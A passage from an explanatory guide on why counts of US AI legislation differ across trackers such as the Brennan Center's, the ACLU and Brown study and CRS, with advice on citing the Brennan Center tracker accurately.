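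The Forum's list also includes bills that the Brennan Center's test would probably exclude. The AI Workforce Training Act, for example, would give employers a tax credit for 30% of what they spend on AI training, up to $2,500 per employee a year. It wouldn't restrict AI, require anyone to disclose its use or direct agencies to adopt it.

Brown University's AISLE portal, which covers bills from across the country, offers more detail on fewer bills. According to the MacArthur Foundation, which funds the center behind it, the portal opened with 5,000 bills in its library and profiles of 100. The profiles are the better source for understanding a bill. They use a common framework to assess how each bill deals with matters such as transparency, bias and labor, but don't grade it. The library is much less selective, and some of its bills seem to be "AI in name only", so the 5,000 figure is a poor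 estimate of how many bills would regulate AI.

### Why the totals differ

The definition of an AI bill makes the largest difference to federal counts. For instance, *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* and a paper on local officials' opinions both give higher totals for Congress than the tracker does.

| Source | What it counts | Period | Federal total |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) | Legislation that focused on AI or contained language about it | 116th Congress, 2019–2021 | 173 |
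| *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) | "AI-related bills" | 2023 only | 181 |
| ChatGPT Is Eating the World | Major bills that expressly regulate or affect AI, including unintroduced drafts | Two years, to April 2024 | 41 |
| Brennan Center tracker | Bills that meet the inclusion test | 118th Congress, 2023–2025 | Over 150 |

A trend is only meaningful if one source counted every year by the same rule. Comparing the first and last rows could suggest that Congress lost interest in AI after the release of ChatGPT, but the second row suggests the opposite. The same paper puts the total for 2022 at 88, so by that measure the number of bills doubled in a year. It also gives more bills for 2023 alone than the tracker lists for the whole 118th Congress.

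A broader definition can raise the total. For *Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy*, a report from the American Civil Liberties Union and Brown University, Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues (2026) searched for about 50 terms, including "facial recognition", "deep fake" and "chat bot", and found 240 federal bills and 1,564 state bills introduced between January 2023 and mid-April 2025. That period is a few months longer than the 118th Congress, so the definition accounts for only part of the gap between 240 and "over 150".

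Pham and colleagues criticize counts that include any bill mentioning "artificial intelligence", and they tried to remove passing mentions. They dropped an Arizona pornography bill, for example, because it referred to facial recognition only once, and they left out about 89 budget bills. But their rules keep every other bill that contains the phrase "artificial intelligence" even once. Their sample includes a Texas resolution congratulating a high school team for winning an agricultural issues contest, and a Virginia bill on clergy visits to patients. A person applying the Brennan Center's test would almost certainly reject both.

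But a broad search can find bills on facial recognition or automated decisions that never use the words "artificial intelligence", and other researchers can repeat it exactly. Pham and colleagues also used software to group the bills by the words they contain. Of the 240 federal bills, 122 fell into a group associated with task forces and commissions, and 31 fell into one on consumer protection and the regulation of AI systems. The groups overlap and the method is approximate, but the results suggest that many federal AI bills would create an advisory body or order a study before anyone imposes rules. The official policy areas can't show this because they describe only a bill's subject.

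Companion bills can also raise a total, because a list that gives the House and Senate versions separate rows counts the same proposal twice. In June 2026, Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) listed both versions of the TRAIN Act in one row. American Action Forum has a row for the House bill and a column noting that it has a companion. It is unclear whether the Brennan Center counted companion bills separately in its total of over 150.

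The combined total of the tracker's tables for the two Congresses measures how many bills members filed, but it would overstate how many different ideas they had, because reintroduced bills, such as the TRAIN Act, are counted twice.

Whether a count includes state bills affects its total the most. State bills make up 87% of the bills that Pham and colleagues found. CITRIS Policy Lab's *Federal & State AI Legislation* describes another combined federal and state list, from the University of California, Berkeley, with over 1,000 bills and laws that contain AI keywords. Most of the bills in a headline about "1,000 AI bills" are therefore likely to be state bills.

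Even lists of state bills for the same year differ in their totals. For 2024, Nazareno and Douglas-Glenn give 470 bills, while MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation* gives over 600. Comparing lists can catch omissions, and the University of Denver's Center for Analytics and Innovation with Data does this by checking its state tracker against NCSL's database.

### How to word a citation

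A citation of the tracker should name the Congress, the as-of date and the inclusion criteria. For the 118th Congress, a safe sentence would be "The Brennan Center lists over 150 bills introduced in the 118th Congress (2023–2025) that would, at their core, regulate, study or expand the use of AI." The phrase "regulate, study or expand" summarizes the nine criteria, so a research paper should quote them in full or link to them.

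The as-of date matters more for the 119th Congress, because members are still introducing bills. A sentence could begin "As of September 26, 2025, the tracker listed ...", with the date and number taken from the same copy of the table. A writer who gives a share, such as the percentage of bills on elections, should also say who assigned the topics.

A reference to the tracker needs a date of access and, ideally, a link to an archived copy. The web address that Nazareno and Douglas-Glenn cited in 2025 now leads to Ruppert's November 2026 version, so readers who follow it may not see the list they used. The named author has also changed since 2024, so the reference should name the author listed on the version the writer consulted.

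A statement about the tracker's counts needs an accurate verb as well as an accurate number. Members "introduced" the bills on the list. "Passed" is ambiguous because it can mean that a committee, one chamber or both chambers approved a bill. "Enacted" is the clearest word for a bill that became law.

The tracker's statement that none of its 118th Congress bills became law needs context, because Congress enacted AI provisions in other legislation. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) counts hundreds of bills containing the term "artificial intelligence" since the 115th Congress, which began in 2017, fewer than 30 of which had become law by May 2025. Nearly half of those were AI provisions in spending or defense acts. The report's examples from the 118th Congress include an aviation act that covers the use of AI for airport safety and an act on equipment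 for detecting fentanyl.
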